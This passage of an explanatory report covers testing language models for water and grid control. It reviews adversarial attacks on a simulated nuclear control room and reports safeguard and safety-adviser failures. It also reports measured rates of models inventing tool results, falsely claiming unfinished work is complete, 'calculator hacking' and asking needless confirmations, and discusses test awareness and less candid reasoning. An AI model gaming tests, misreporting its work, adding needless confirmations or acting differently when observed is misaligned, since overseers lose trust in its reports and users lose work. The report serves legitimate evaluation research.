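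*Decision System Engineering* cites a related finding about using an imperfect score to choose the best of many outputs. As the number of outputs grows, the chosen output's score keeps rising, but its true quality peaks and then falls. Beyond some point, the extra outputs that score higher do so mostly because of errors in the scoring.

### A rule for choosing a model

Because of these problems, the company should set minimum requirements before it sees any results, then rank only the models that meet them, and finally give the chosen model a test that nobody has used before.

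Suppose a grid company wants a model to advise on switching. It requires no dangerous recommendations in 300 hazardous cases and at least 70% accuracy when one sensor reading is missing. It also decides in advance that if the leading models are too close to separate, it will take the one that is most consistent between runs. Five candidates get these invented results:

| Model | Dangerous recommendations in 300 hazardous cases | Accuracy with a reading missing | Accuracy on 400 ordinary questions |
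|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 58% | 86% |
| B | 4 | 77% | 88% |
| C | 0 | 74% | 84% |
| D | 0 | 76% | 83% |
| E | 1 | 71% | 81% |

Model B has the best score on ordinary questions but gives the most dangerous advice, so it fails the first requirement, as does E. Model A comes second on ordinary questions but does badly when a reading is missing. D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of difference between models with equal scores. If the company now lowered its requirement to 55% to let A back in, the requirement would no longer constrain its choice.

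That leaves C and D. A gap of 1 point on 400 questions could easily be due to chance, so the company chooses D, which gave more consistent answers. The company then tests D on 300 new hazardous cases, 400 new ordinary questions and new cases with a missing reading. If D meets the requirements again and scores 82% on the ordinary questions, the company should report 82%, not 83%.

The new hazardous cases matter more than the new ordinary questions. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that gives dangerous advice 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing, so a company that screens many models will sometimes pick one that passed by luck. Requiring zero errors would also fail a much safer model, with a rate of one in 1,000, about 26% of the time. With more cases, a company could allow a few errors and still pass fewer dangerous models and reject fewer safer ones.

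If D fails the final test, the company can try C on the same reserved cases, provided nobody has changed C after seeing how D failed. The company can't repeat this many times, because if five models with the 1% rate took the final hazardous cases, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one passed. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and write new cases when it reaches the limit.

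Keeping the final test secret is harder with a rented model, because the questions have to go to the vendor's computers. The contract should forbid the vendor from storing or training on the questions, and the company should send them only after it has chosen a model. A small utility could leave the reserved questions with an industry body, which could also record how many versions each vendor had submitted.

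## Language models operating simulated plants and grids

In most of the tests described so far, a model answers questions. If a model will change a chlorine dose or close a switch, engineers also have to let it act and measure what happens to the water or the current. They start with a simulator so that the model's mistakes don't harm a real plant or grid.

### Why the physical result matters more than the text

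A decision in power engineering can read well and still be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) gives the example of a sensible-sounding plan for restoring power that cuts off the wrong feeder, a line that supplies a group of customers. An engineer skimming the plan could miss the mistake, as could a second language model grading it, but a program that recalculates the currents and voltages would find it. The benchmark uses such programs to check solutions to 41 kinds of task. It records the model's explanation but gives no credit for it, and a solution that breaks any hard limit scores zero.

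A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a safe action either. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a chemical reactor losing its cooling. A model may identify the fault but then rely on a suspect flow reading, or recommend a step it has no authority to take. The paper's framework checks the evidence, authority and predicted physical effect of each proposed action. An action that fails any of these checks gets no overall score, even if the diagnosis is good. But a model that is unsure of the diagnosis can still pass by recommending that staff wait, check a reading or call someone senior. At the water plant, a model with conflicting readings from two chlorine sensors should get full credit for asking a technician to take a sample.

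### From written questions to a live system

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, review the use of language models to run computer networks and cloud services. They arrange tests in five steps of increasing realism, which would look roughly like this at the water plant:

| Kind of test | At the water plant | What a good result supports |
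|---|---|---|
| Written questions | The model answers questions about dosing and alarms | It can produce plausible advice |
| Replayed tool use | The model chooses which recorded readings and logs to look up | It gathers useful evidence and knows when to stop |
| Sandbox | The model changes the dose in a simulated plant | Its actions keep the simulated plant within limits |
| Live testbed | The model runs a small working test plant while engineers cause faults | It copes with noisy readings and failing equipment |
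| Limited live use with rollback | The model doses one small part of the real system, and software can restore the last safe setting | The operator can detect and undo its bad changes |

Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for models that only read data and much weaker evidence for models that change settings. A vendor may have excellent results on written questions but none from a sandbox, so an operator should ask which kind of test produced each score.

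In *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?*, Akinpelu, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave models live electricity-market data and other tools for 243 tasks. The models had to choose tools and run calculations, but nothing they did affected a grid. Three other language models graded the results.

Limited live use has to include both harmful and harmless changes. In an invented example from Bilal and colleagues, engineers try 20 of each, and the system reverses 18 harmful changes and two harmless ones. The operator needs the reversal rate for each type of change and the uncertainty in each rate. The combined rate of 50% would be useless. With only 20 harmful changes, a detection rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 97%.

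The experiments below were all run only in simulation. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives a practical reason for using simulators: experiments on physical hardware are slow and require a lot of setup.

### A simulated nuclear control room

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether an attacker can make a team of language models lose control of a simulated nuclear plant. The researchers work at the company AIM Intelligence and at KAERI, South Korea's atomic energy research institute.

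Five copies of the same model play the control-room staff. One is the supervisor with final authority, two run the reactor and turbine sides of the plant, one does minor jobs in the field, and one is a safety adviser who reviews decisions independently. The simulated plant has 14 variables, such as coolant temperature and pressure. Ordinary software sorts every proposed action by its potential impact. It blocks some actions, such as disabling a safety system, and sends other high-impact actions to a simulated human for approval.

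The simulator also tracks six critical safety functions, including removing heat from the reactor core and containing radioactive material. After each time step, it calculates whether each function is intact, degraded or lost. A session ends as soon as one is lost. The researchers count the loss as harm, so they don't need another language model to judge whether the team's messages sounded dangerous.

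An attacking program can send messages to the team for up to ten turns. For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues recorded 149 adversarial sessions and replayed the same messages to four models. Some sessions began with the plant running normally and others with a small coolant leak.

| Model | Sessions in which a safety function was lost | Rate | 95% interval | Sessions lost by this model alone |
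|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% | 5.2–14.4% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2–17.5% | 13 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 | 11.4% | 7.2–17.5% | 8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 | 12.1% | 7.8–18.3% | 9 |

These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the simple standard error when a rate is close to zero:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

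Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is 149 and *z* is 1.96. Every session was an attack, so the rates do not estimate how often a plant would fail in normal use.

### Why these rates cannot rank the models

Claude did best and Gemma worst, but they were only five sessions apart. Based on the published counts, both models lost at most six of the same sessions. If they lost six in common, Claude alone lost seven and Gemma alone lost 12. If the two models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would happen about 36% of the time. With fewer shared losses, the evidence for a difference would be even weaker.

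The ranking changed in another run, in which Lee and colleagues generated new attacks separately for GPT-5.4 mini and Claude. Each model had 574 valid sessions. GPT lost a safety function in 23.7% of them and Claude in 37.5%. That gap is too large to be due to chance alone, but the two models did not face the same messages. An operator would have chosen GPT based on this run alone, but probably Claude based on the replay alone.

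Both models also failed much more often against new attacks than against recorded ones. An attacker who can react to a model's replies is probably more dangerous than a fixed script, but the researchers filtered the recorded sessions before replaying them, which may explain part of the difference.

No session defeated all four models, and 50 of the 149 defeated at least one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have nearly separate weaknesses. They suggest that a panel of all four, in which any member could veto an action, would have blocked all 50 attacks. However, if the models' failures were simply independent, the expected number of sessions defeating at least one would be

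149 × [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)] ≈ 55

and the expected number defeating all four would be 149 × *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄, or about 0.02. The actual results of 50 and 0 are close to what independence predicts, so they are not evidence that the models compensate for each other's weaknesses. They do suggest that an attack's success against one model is a poor guide to its success against another, so each model needs its own tests.

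Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the panel result is a best case. A model that survived a session in its own run might still approve the fatal action if another model proposed it. Requiring unanimous agreement could also delay urgent actions, an effect the experiment didn't measure.

### Testing a model with its actual safeguards

The control room has ten optional safeguards, such as a two-person check on high-impact actions and a requirement to cite a procedure. Lee and colleagues report that these helped one model and hurt another. The clearest example comes from the run with new attacks, with the plant starting in normal operation and the safety adviser switched on:

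| Model | No optional safeguards | All ten safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 13 of 72 sessions lost (18.1%) | 1 of 72 (1.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 72 (33.3%) | 31 of 72 (43.1%) |

GPT improved by 17 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 26), so the safeguards very probably helped. Claude's rate rose by 10 points, but the interval runs from −6 to 26, so the rise could easily be chance. The two changes differ by 26 points (interval 8 to 45), which is better evidence that the safeguards worked less well for Claude.

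This setting produced the most extreme result, though, and luck tends to exaggerate extreme results. Across all settings, the safeguards lowered GPT's average rate from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised Claude's from 36.4% to 38.5%. The changes differ by 9 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 19.5. Lee and colleagues have therefore shown that an operator can't assume a safeguard will work equally well for every model, but they haven't shown that these safeguards made Claude more dangerous.

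Two things could plausibly explain a difference. Some safeguards act only on requests in a recognisable format, and Lee and colleagues suspect that Claude wrote more of its harmful replies as ordinary prose. The safety adviser is also a language model, and when Claude served as the adviser, it approved many of the malicious requests that GPT had vetoed. If a water company used the same model to give chlorine advice and to check it, replacing that model would also change the safeguard.

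Conventional software safeguards can be very effective. *FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tested five small language models on restoring power to simulated local grids after a fault. Before a model could connect customers to a neighbouring line, a guard program calculated the resulting currents and voltages and rejected anything outside the limits. No unsafe action got through, but the guard rejected 15,706 actions, 96.4% of which would have caused a physical violation. The perfect safety record was therefore due to the guard rather than the models. An operator should record what a guard blocks as well as what gets past it, because the blocked actions show how often safety depended on the guard working.

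This guard also had access to the exact state of the simulated grid. No utility has that information, so a guard on a real grid would rely on sensors, some of which may be wrong.

A model's performance also depends on its instructions and agent program. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary cut the instructions down to little more than the required format, one model did much worse and another did slightly better. In Trashchenkov's tests, the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 with one agent program and 0.44 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large. The operator should test the model with the same instructions, agent program and safeguards it will use in the plant, and test again when any of them changes.

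### Searching for dangerous double failures

Grid engineers routinely study what would happen if two pieces of equipment failed together. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this task. Its simulated grid has 39 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect) and 46 lines and transformers, which can fail in 1,035 different pairs. An agent may check only 80 pairs in the simulator and must then report the 20 that would cause the worst overloads. A hidden program calculates the effects of all 1,035 pairs and scores the report.

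The main score counts only the pairs that the agent both checked and reported:

score = (worst 20 pairs that the agent checked and reported) / 20

An agent that guesses a dangerous pair correctly without checking it gets no credit. This rule is strict but reasonable, because a utility can't justify leaving a line in service with a lucky guess. Mylonas and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that declare a grid secure without evidence. For comparison, they included a simple program that reported likely pairs without checking any, and it scored zero.

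The table shows averages over eight versions of the grid with different demand and generation.

| Method | Checks used (of 80) | Worst 20 pairs checked (%) | Worst 20 pairs checked and reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: most heavily loaded equipment first | 80 | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Random choice | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| Command-R 35B | 19 | 13 | 2 |
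| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Mistral-Nemo stopped after about a third of its checks, so it missed almost every dangerous pair. Command-R found more dangerous pairs than Qwen3.5 with far fewer checks, but submitted a report for only one of the eight grids. Software could require an agent to run all its allotted checks or submit a report, but that wouldn't help Qwen3.5, which followed the procedure perfectly and did no better than chance.

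The simple rule beat GPT-5.5 by 22 percentage points, even though GPT-5.5 had a tool that could produce the same ranking. GPT-5.5's results also varied more between grids, with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 2 for the rule. GPT-5.5 did usually find a pair almost as severe as the worst one. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads by changing which generators were running, although they had a tool for this.

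Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found a similar result for power restoration. When reports from the grid were noisy, two conventional methods outperformed the best language model. For both tasks, a utility would do better to let conventional software choose the actions and use the language model to explain them, much as the Texas A&M system does.

### One agent on four sizes of grid

Results from a 39-bus test grid may not carry over to a real utility's grid, which can have thousands of buses. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) built an agent from the features common to published designs and tested it on grids of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 buses. The plan was to make ten attempts at each of six tasks with each of two models.

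The easiest task was to find every bus that could supply a new 100-megawatt customer. The next easiest was to check whether a new generator at each bus could provide enough reactive power, which grids need to keep voltages stable. Harder tasks involved equipment failures and how to deal with them. The table shows successful attempts.

| Grid size (buses) | Model | Sites for a new customer | Reactive power check | Four harder tasks |
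|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None |
| 100 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None |
| 1,000 | GPT-5.4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None |
| 1,000 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | None |
| 10,000 | Both | No results | No results | No results |
| 100,000 | Both | No results | No results | No results |

Even GPT-5.4's perfect scores are only modest evidence in its favor, because ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

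DeepSeek failed half its attempts at the easiest task because it left out the customer's reactive power. When it tried to correct the mistake, the agent's software treated the new request as a repeat of the old one and returned the old results. A utility that changed only the model might never have found the software fault.

Software also caused the failures on the largest grids. The program copied the whole network for each possible site, so the work grew roughly with the square of the number of buses, and a grid of 10,000 buses took about 10,000 times as much work as one of 100. The description of the grid also became too long for the models to process. Tsybina and colleagues report that a newer version of the agent can do the two easier tasks on 10,000 buses but still runs out of memory at 100,000. The results by grid size therefore mainly reflect this program as it was in mid-2026, rather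 than the limits of language models.

The agent failed the harder tasks for a different reason, since it could not do them even on 100 buses. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.4 processed 50,000 to 100,000 tokens without sending any equipment failures to the simulator. Tsybina and colleagues blame a lack of detailed procedures and supporting functions. *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026), published two months later, supports this explanation. In that study, an agent based on Claude Code was given written procedures and suitable tools, and it completed a specialised check of a power-plant model against measured data.

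Even when the calculations were right, the agent sometimes picked the wrong numbers from them or made recommendations that didn't match the results. These errors may matter more to a utility than a program that returns nothing, because staff will notice missing output but may act on a confident recommendation without comparing it with the figures.

### What the simulators leave out

All of these simulators simplify the physics. NRT-Bench uses an abstract model of a plant, so its results concern how a team of models responds to attack, not how a reactor behaves. The grid in PowerAgentBench-SS has no voltage limits or reactive power, so a pair of failures that would cause a voltage collapse on a real grid could look harmless. The benchmark also ignores the first seconds after a fault, which a companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), is meant to cover. *NuHF Claw* (2026) connects its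 control-room agent to a more realistic simulator, which engineers developed and validated for a particular gas-cooled reactor. A plant that already trains its staff on such a simulator could use it to test a model.

A simulator's scoring program can also be wrong. In one of Trashchenkov's tests, three agents correctly located a fault in the same section of a line, but the program marked them all wrong because its model of the fault indicators contained an error. The benchmark's own checks had missed the error because the reference solution used the same code. If every candidate model fails a test in the same way, engineers should work out the answer by hand before rejecting the models.

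The simulated human in NRT-Bench approves or refuses actions by fixed rules. Real control-room staff might recognise a suspicious request that the rules would allow, or approve a bad one during a night shift because the model has been right all week. An operator that relies on human approval has to test the approval process with its own staff, including during night shifts.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time. Lee and colleagues generated some of theirs against one particular model, so the set may favour attacks that exploit that model's weaknesses. They plan to release the sessions publicly, so developers could train on them. An operator should keep the recorded sessions for comparing versions of its system, and have security specialists write new attacks against the version it intends to install.

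Most of the models in these experiments are small or old. Lee and colleagues call theirs frontier models, but GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were their developers' cheaper versions, and Mistral-Nemo dates from 2024. More capable models can already do much better on small engineering problems. An agent using GPT-5.5 averaged 0.97 on Trashchenkov's public tasks and 0.995 on newly generated ones. But each of those tasks requires only one solution, and nobody is trying to mislead the model. A utility considering a newer model would still need to test it on a long sequence of actions, under attack and with its safeguards in place.

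## Predicting behaviour before release by simulating use

A simulated plant tests a model only in situations that engineers have thought of. To predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, OpenAI has tried another kind of simulation, in which the new model answers messages that people sent to an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this method on the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

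### How the replay works

The researchers start with a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from which software has removed names and other identifying details. They pick a user's message in each conversation and delete everything after it. The new model reads what is left and writes the next reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. GPT-5 then grades each reply against a fixed description of every known kind, and the share of replies it flags is the predicted rate. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

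The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were types of harmful content, such as help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. It used about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the other three models.

The sample left out business accounts, software that connects directly to the models, and conversations with attached files. An engineer who uploads a pump manual through a company account would not appear in it, so the measured rates may not apply to a utility.

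### Predicted and actual rates

The table shows six of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misreporting tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
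| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method predicted the threefold rise in false tool results almost exactly. It predicted that the last two behaviours would become less common, but both became more common, and calculator hacking was 21 times more common than predicted. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases.

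When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For harmful content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which reuse difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, were right in seven of the 13.

A method that needs no simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation beat this guess on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was not significantly better (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially. Buyers most need to know about these behaviours, but nobody can tell in advance which they will be.

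The timing also weakens the evidence. OpenAI registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. It improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before the team looked at the results. The researchers later found two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and correcting them reduced the simulation's advantage. The corrected advantage over the difficult prompts has a *p*-value of 0.047, which Williams and colleagues say should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI made entirely before release, did not clearly beat either rival.

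### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the test setup. Most of the largest errors remained. The researchers suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and have since fixed this. They estimate that with a perfect setup the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

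Other limits are harder to remove. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The researchers established only afterwards that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour.

The grader also reads the model's written reasoning to detect dishonesty, which works only if that reasoning is candid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning.

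Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. OpenAI could not run an unreleased model on live systems, so it used another language model to imitate the tools' replies. In tests on coding work, a judge model saw a real session and an imitated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could see the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool replies and read-only versions of network services.

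OpenAI later used a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. A water company could not copy this method directly, because the recorded readings no longer apply if the new model chooses a different chlorine dose. The company would need an engineering simulator to calculate new readings.

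### Test awareness

Test awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because its actions will not affect real equipment such as pumps. In either case, the test result would be a poor predictor of its behaviour in real use.

Evidence that models can tell when they are being tested grew quickly in 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier findings that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the exact purpose of a test of its alignment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

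Li and colleagues gave 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not measure how often a model considers whether it is being tested when nobody asks, or acts on its conclusion.

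A model may also recognise a test even when its output doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and real ones. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model's output too often mentioned that it was being tested.

Realistic inputs make simulated use much harder for a model to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It correctly labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary tests, often based on obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

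Li and colleagues found that conversations written by some companies' models look more like tests than those written by other companies' models, even after another model has rewritten up to the last nine messages. A utility that tests one vendor's model on old conversations from another vendor's model may therefore get a less realistic test than OpenAI did, because OpenAI replayed conversations from its own models.

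GPT-5.2 is also no longer current. Transformer reported that the evaluation company Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra and said the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, because of its higher test awareness.

A utility can easily check whether a candidate model can tell test questions from real ones. It could mix 100 of each and ask the model to sort them. If the model sorts 95% correctly, engineers should look for features that distinguish the tests, such as perfect spelling, round numbers or a site called "Plant A".

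### How many clean trials a claim needs

Even a perfectly realistic test needs a large number of trials to show that a failure is rare. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This gives the 3/*n* rule used in earlier sections. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, an operator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the operator needs about 4,700 trials in total. With two failures, it needs about 6,300.

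The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only 80%, the operator needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000.

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, gives a sense of how strict these numbers are. It sets one scale for protection that acts occasionally, such as the circuit that stops the chlorine pump, and another for systems that act often or continuously. The last column of each table below gives the evidence needed to show, by testing alone, that a system is below the band's upper limit.

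| Safety integrity level | Failures per demand (occasional use) | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
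| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

A model that resets the chlorine dose every 15 minutes belongs in the second table. Showing that it meets even level 1 would take about 1.2 million decisions without a failure, which a company could collect only in a simulator.

Engineers choose the level based on the hazard. Suppose a plant without protection would release a dangerous dose once every two years, and the company will accept one every 400 years. The protection must then reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which a chart from the equipment maker PR electronics places in level 2. It may therefore fail at most once in 200 demands, and showing this takes 600 trials without a failure.

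Six hundred clean trials would not make a language model a level 2 device. A level applies to one safety function, not a whole system, according to the software company itemis. ABB, which makes industrial control equipment, adds that engineers must also assess the system's architecture and "systematic capability", which covers the quality of its design process. The comparison is useful mainly for rejecting claims. For example, a vendor with 200 clean tests has not met even the numerical part of level 2.

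### Three assumptions behind the rule

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the inputs represent real use, and that the model stays the same. All three assumptions are hard to meet with language models.

The dosing model would make 3,000 decisions in about a month. But the river changes little in 15 minutes, so a model that handles one reading well will probably handle the next one too. A dry month may contain only a few dozen independent trials, which would support a claim of perhaps 1 failure in 10 at most. Related test questions, such as those taken from one manual, have the same weakness. If the model passes every test, engineers can't tell how serious this weakness is, because they need some failures to see whether they cluster.

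Asking the same question many times doesn't help much either. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, Phi-4, a small open-weight model, had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording, but a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Thousands of harmless answers to the original wording would not have revealed that risk.

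Unrepresentative inputs matter most in emergencies. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 questions to a model comes during an emergency, and the model gets half of those wrong. A random sample of 3,000 questions would contain about three from emergencies, and there would be a 22% chance that the model got none of them wrong. Even if it answered all three correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies would be 63%.

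The third assumption fails whenever a vendor updates the model or someone edits its instructions. Williams and colleagues found that typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases. Changes to ChatGPT's hidden instructions may partly explain this. The operator therefore needs a rule for when a test result expires.

### Extrapolating to rarer failures

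Some researchers have tried to estimate rare failures without running all the trials. A question can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if the first few answers are fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance, *p*, for several hundred questions. They found that, among the riskiest questions, −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest and extend it to larger numbers of questions.

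Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. If *p* is the chance of a bad answer, −ln *p* has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest question in 10,000 will have a chance of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. Overall, 72% of their forecasts for the riskiest question were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 questions to forecast the result for 90,000, the figure was 86%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

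When the forecast failure rate is 1 in 5,000, the true rate could be 1 in 500, and that factor of ten is a whole safety integrity level. An operator can therefore use the method as a warning of a problem, but not as a replacement for 3,000 trials without a failure.

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a bad answer to a single question more precisely. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe copy that gives bad answers often, then correct for how much more likely the copy was to give each one:

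*p* ≈ (1/*k*) Σ *h_i* × P_original(answer *i*) / P_unsafe(answer *i*)

Here *k* is the number of answers, and *h_i* is 1 if answer *i* is bad and 0 otherwise. If half of the copy's answers are bad, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to give each bad answer, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate rates of about this size from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling.

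The method requires the model's weights, so an operator can use it on an open-weight model but not on a rented one. The researchers tested it only on small models that gave a single reply without reasoning first. Both this method and that of Jones and colleagues assume that future questions will resemble the tested ones, so a company whose records cover a dry year cannot use either to predict how a model will behave in a flood.

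### What a utility could copy

A water company has far fewer conversations than OpenAI. If technicians ask its search tool 50 questions a day, it collects about 18,000 a year. That is still useful, because 18,000 independent replies with no failures would support a claim that fewer than 1 in 6,000 replies fail.

An audit trail like the one described earlier would let the company replay its questions, as long as the trail also includes the readings and instructions the model received. These records may be sensitive, so the company should decide where they can be sent before sharing them with a new vendor.

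The company should first have its current model replay its own conversations, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. If the replies contain noticeably more or fewer errors than the originals, the setup is at fault, and the company should fix it before testing a new model. It can then replay the conversations with the candidate model, record the predicted error rates, and compare them with the rates in real use a month after installation.

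Grading 18,000 replies by hand would take too long, but a language model can flag suspicious ones for engineers to read. If 18 replies are wrong and this grader flags all of them plus 1% of the good ones, engineers will have about 200 to check. They should also read a random sample of the replies it passed, to estimate how many errors it misses.

A new tool has no past conversations, so the company might borrow some from a similar utility. OpenAI tried a comparable approach with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. But *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the behaviours most closely tied to agents. Borrowed conversations may therefore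 be good enough for testing a search tool, but not a model that changes the chlorine dose.

Emergencies remain the hardest part. If the company's records include two floods, with 30 questions from each, answering all 60 correctly would at best support a failure rate below 5%. The evidence is weaker than that because the questions come from only two floods. If 50 utilities with similar records pooled them, they would have 3,000 questions from as many as 100 floods. The company can also add cases from staff drills and accident reports, or combine ordinary questions with readings recorded during a flood.

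The company should report results for emergencies separately, as with other dangerous mistakes. Emergencies make up only about 0.3% of its questions, so getting 20% of them wrong would raise the overall error rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the company can't collect enough flood cases to test the dosing model properly, a conventional controller should take over during floods.

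## From test results to approval: agents in military command

A water company needs more than 3,000 clean trials to decide whether to install a dosing model. It also has to state what must be true of the model and explain why the trials are a good guide to the model's behaviour at the plant. An assurance case sets this out in three parts. The claim might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 suggested doses are unsafe when the river is within its normal range. The evidence is the 3,000 trials. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, for example that engineers drew the trials at random from three years of records and tested the same version they will install.

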